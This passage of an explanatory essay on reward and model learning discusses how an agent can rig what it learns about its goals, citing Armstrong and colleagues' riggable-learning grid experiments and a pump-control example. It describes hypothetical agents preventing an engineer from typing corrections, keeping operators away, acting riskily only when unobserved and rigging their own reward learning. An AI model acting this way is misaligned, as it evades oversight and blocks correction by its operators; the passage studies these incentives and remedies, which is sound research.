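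The agent can lose this neutrality even without foresight. A new model may lead it to try a worse pump for a few hours. If another model includes the question "Has the operator typed anything today?", it will record lower rewards on days when the operator has typed. The agent may then favour actions that keep the operator away from the keyboard, without representing what the operator does there.

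An agent that does foresee new hypotheses may ask for them. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.25 to the case where the main pump's true rate is 0.8 and the engineer would say so if asked. Otherwise, the rate is 0.5 and the engineer has nothing to add. The main pump's average rate is then 0.575, so without advice the agent runs the backup and expects six good hours in ten. If it asks first, it expects 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5 good hours, so it should give up at most half a good hour to ask.

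An agent with the same foresight but no doubt about its models would do the opposite. Suppose it is certain of the 0.5 model and foresees that the engineer will add the 0.8 model with half of the belief. After the addition, it would rate the main pump at 0.65 and switch to it. By its present beliefs, the switch would lower its expected good hours from six in ten to five, until bad results led it back to the backup, so it has a reason to prevent the engineer from typing, even if the engineer is right. As in the off-switch game, the agent welcomes correction only if it thinks it may be wrong and the human may know better.

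### Influencing what the operator supplies

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can influence what they learn about their own goals. Its example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process *riggable* because the agent's actions affect which reward function it expects to learn. In an *uninfluenceable* process, facts about the world fix the right reward function, and the agent's questions only reveal it. An earlier paper, *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), describes agents that update their values as selecting which values they will come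 to hold.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it went to hear her say so before collecting the money. This earned it 9.5, when going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and so stayed formally undecided. It then took the money and credited itself with 4.9, although it had earned −0.1 under the correct reward function.

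Models of the environment are less open to this, because the environment determines the reward whatever the agent believes. Suppose one engineer would say that the main pump succeeds 90% of the time and another would say 40%. Asking the more optimistic engineer doesn't raise the water level, so an agent that judges its plans by its present beliefs gains nothing from an optimistic model. The child, however, does score more by asking the mother.

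The problem returns if designers reward the agent for its own certainty. An agent that earns a bonus when one hypothesis reaches a probability of 0.8 has a reason to avoid an operator who might suggest a plausible alternative before then.

The agent can also influence an operator by controlling what the operator sees. Suppose all its models predict that high speed is safe and worth 10 dollars an hour, and it foresees that an operator who finds the casing hot will add a warning. The agent currently believes the warning would be false and would cost 10 dollars an hour, so it has a reason to use high speed only when nobody is there. That would prevent the operator from forming the hypothesis the agent most needs.

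An operator who adds candidate goals, such as the one that values the overnight run at −20, faces the full original problem. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that humans can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable".

Their remedy is to make the agent learn what people would have said if it had followed some fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on, so the agent gains nothing by writing the message itself. In the grid experiments, agents that learned this way went straight to the money or the stethoscope when they already knew the mother's answer. When they didn't know it, they went to ask her, unless the parents were certain to agree, in which case they asked the father, who was nearer.

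For the pump, the operator could form hypotheses from a log recorded on a fixed schedule before the agent took control. The agent couldn't affect that log by choosing when to run the pump at high speed. But the log would contain no high-speed hours unless someone had put them in the schedule, so the operator would have to think of the danger before seeing any sign of it.
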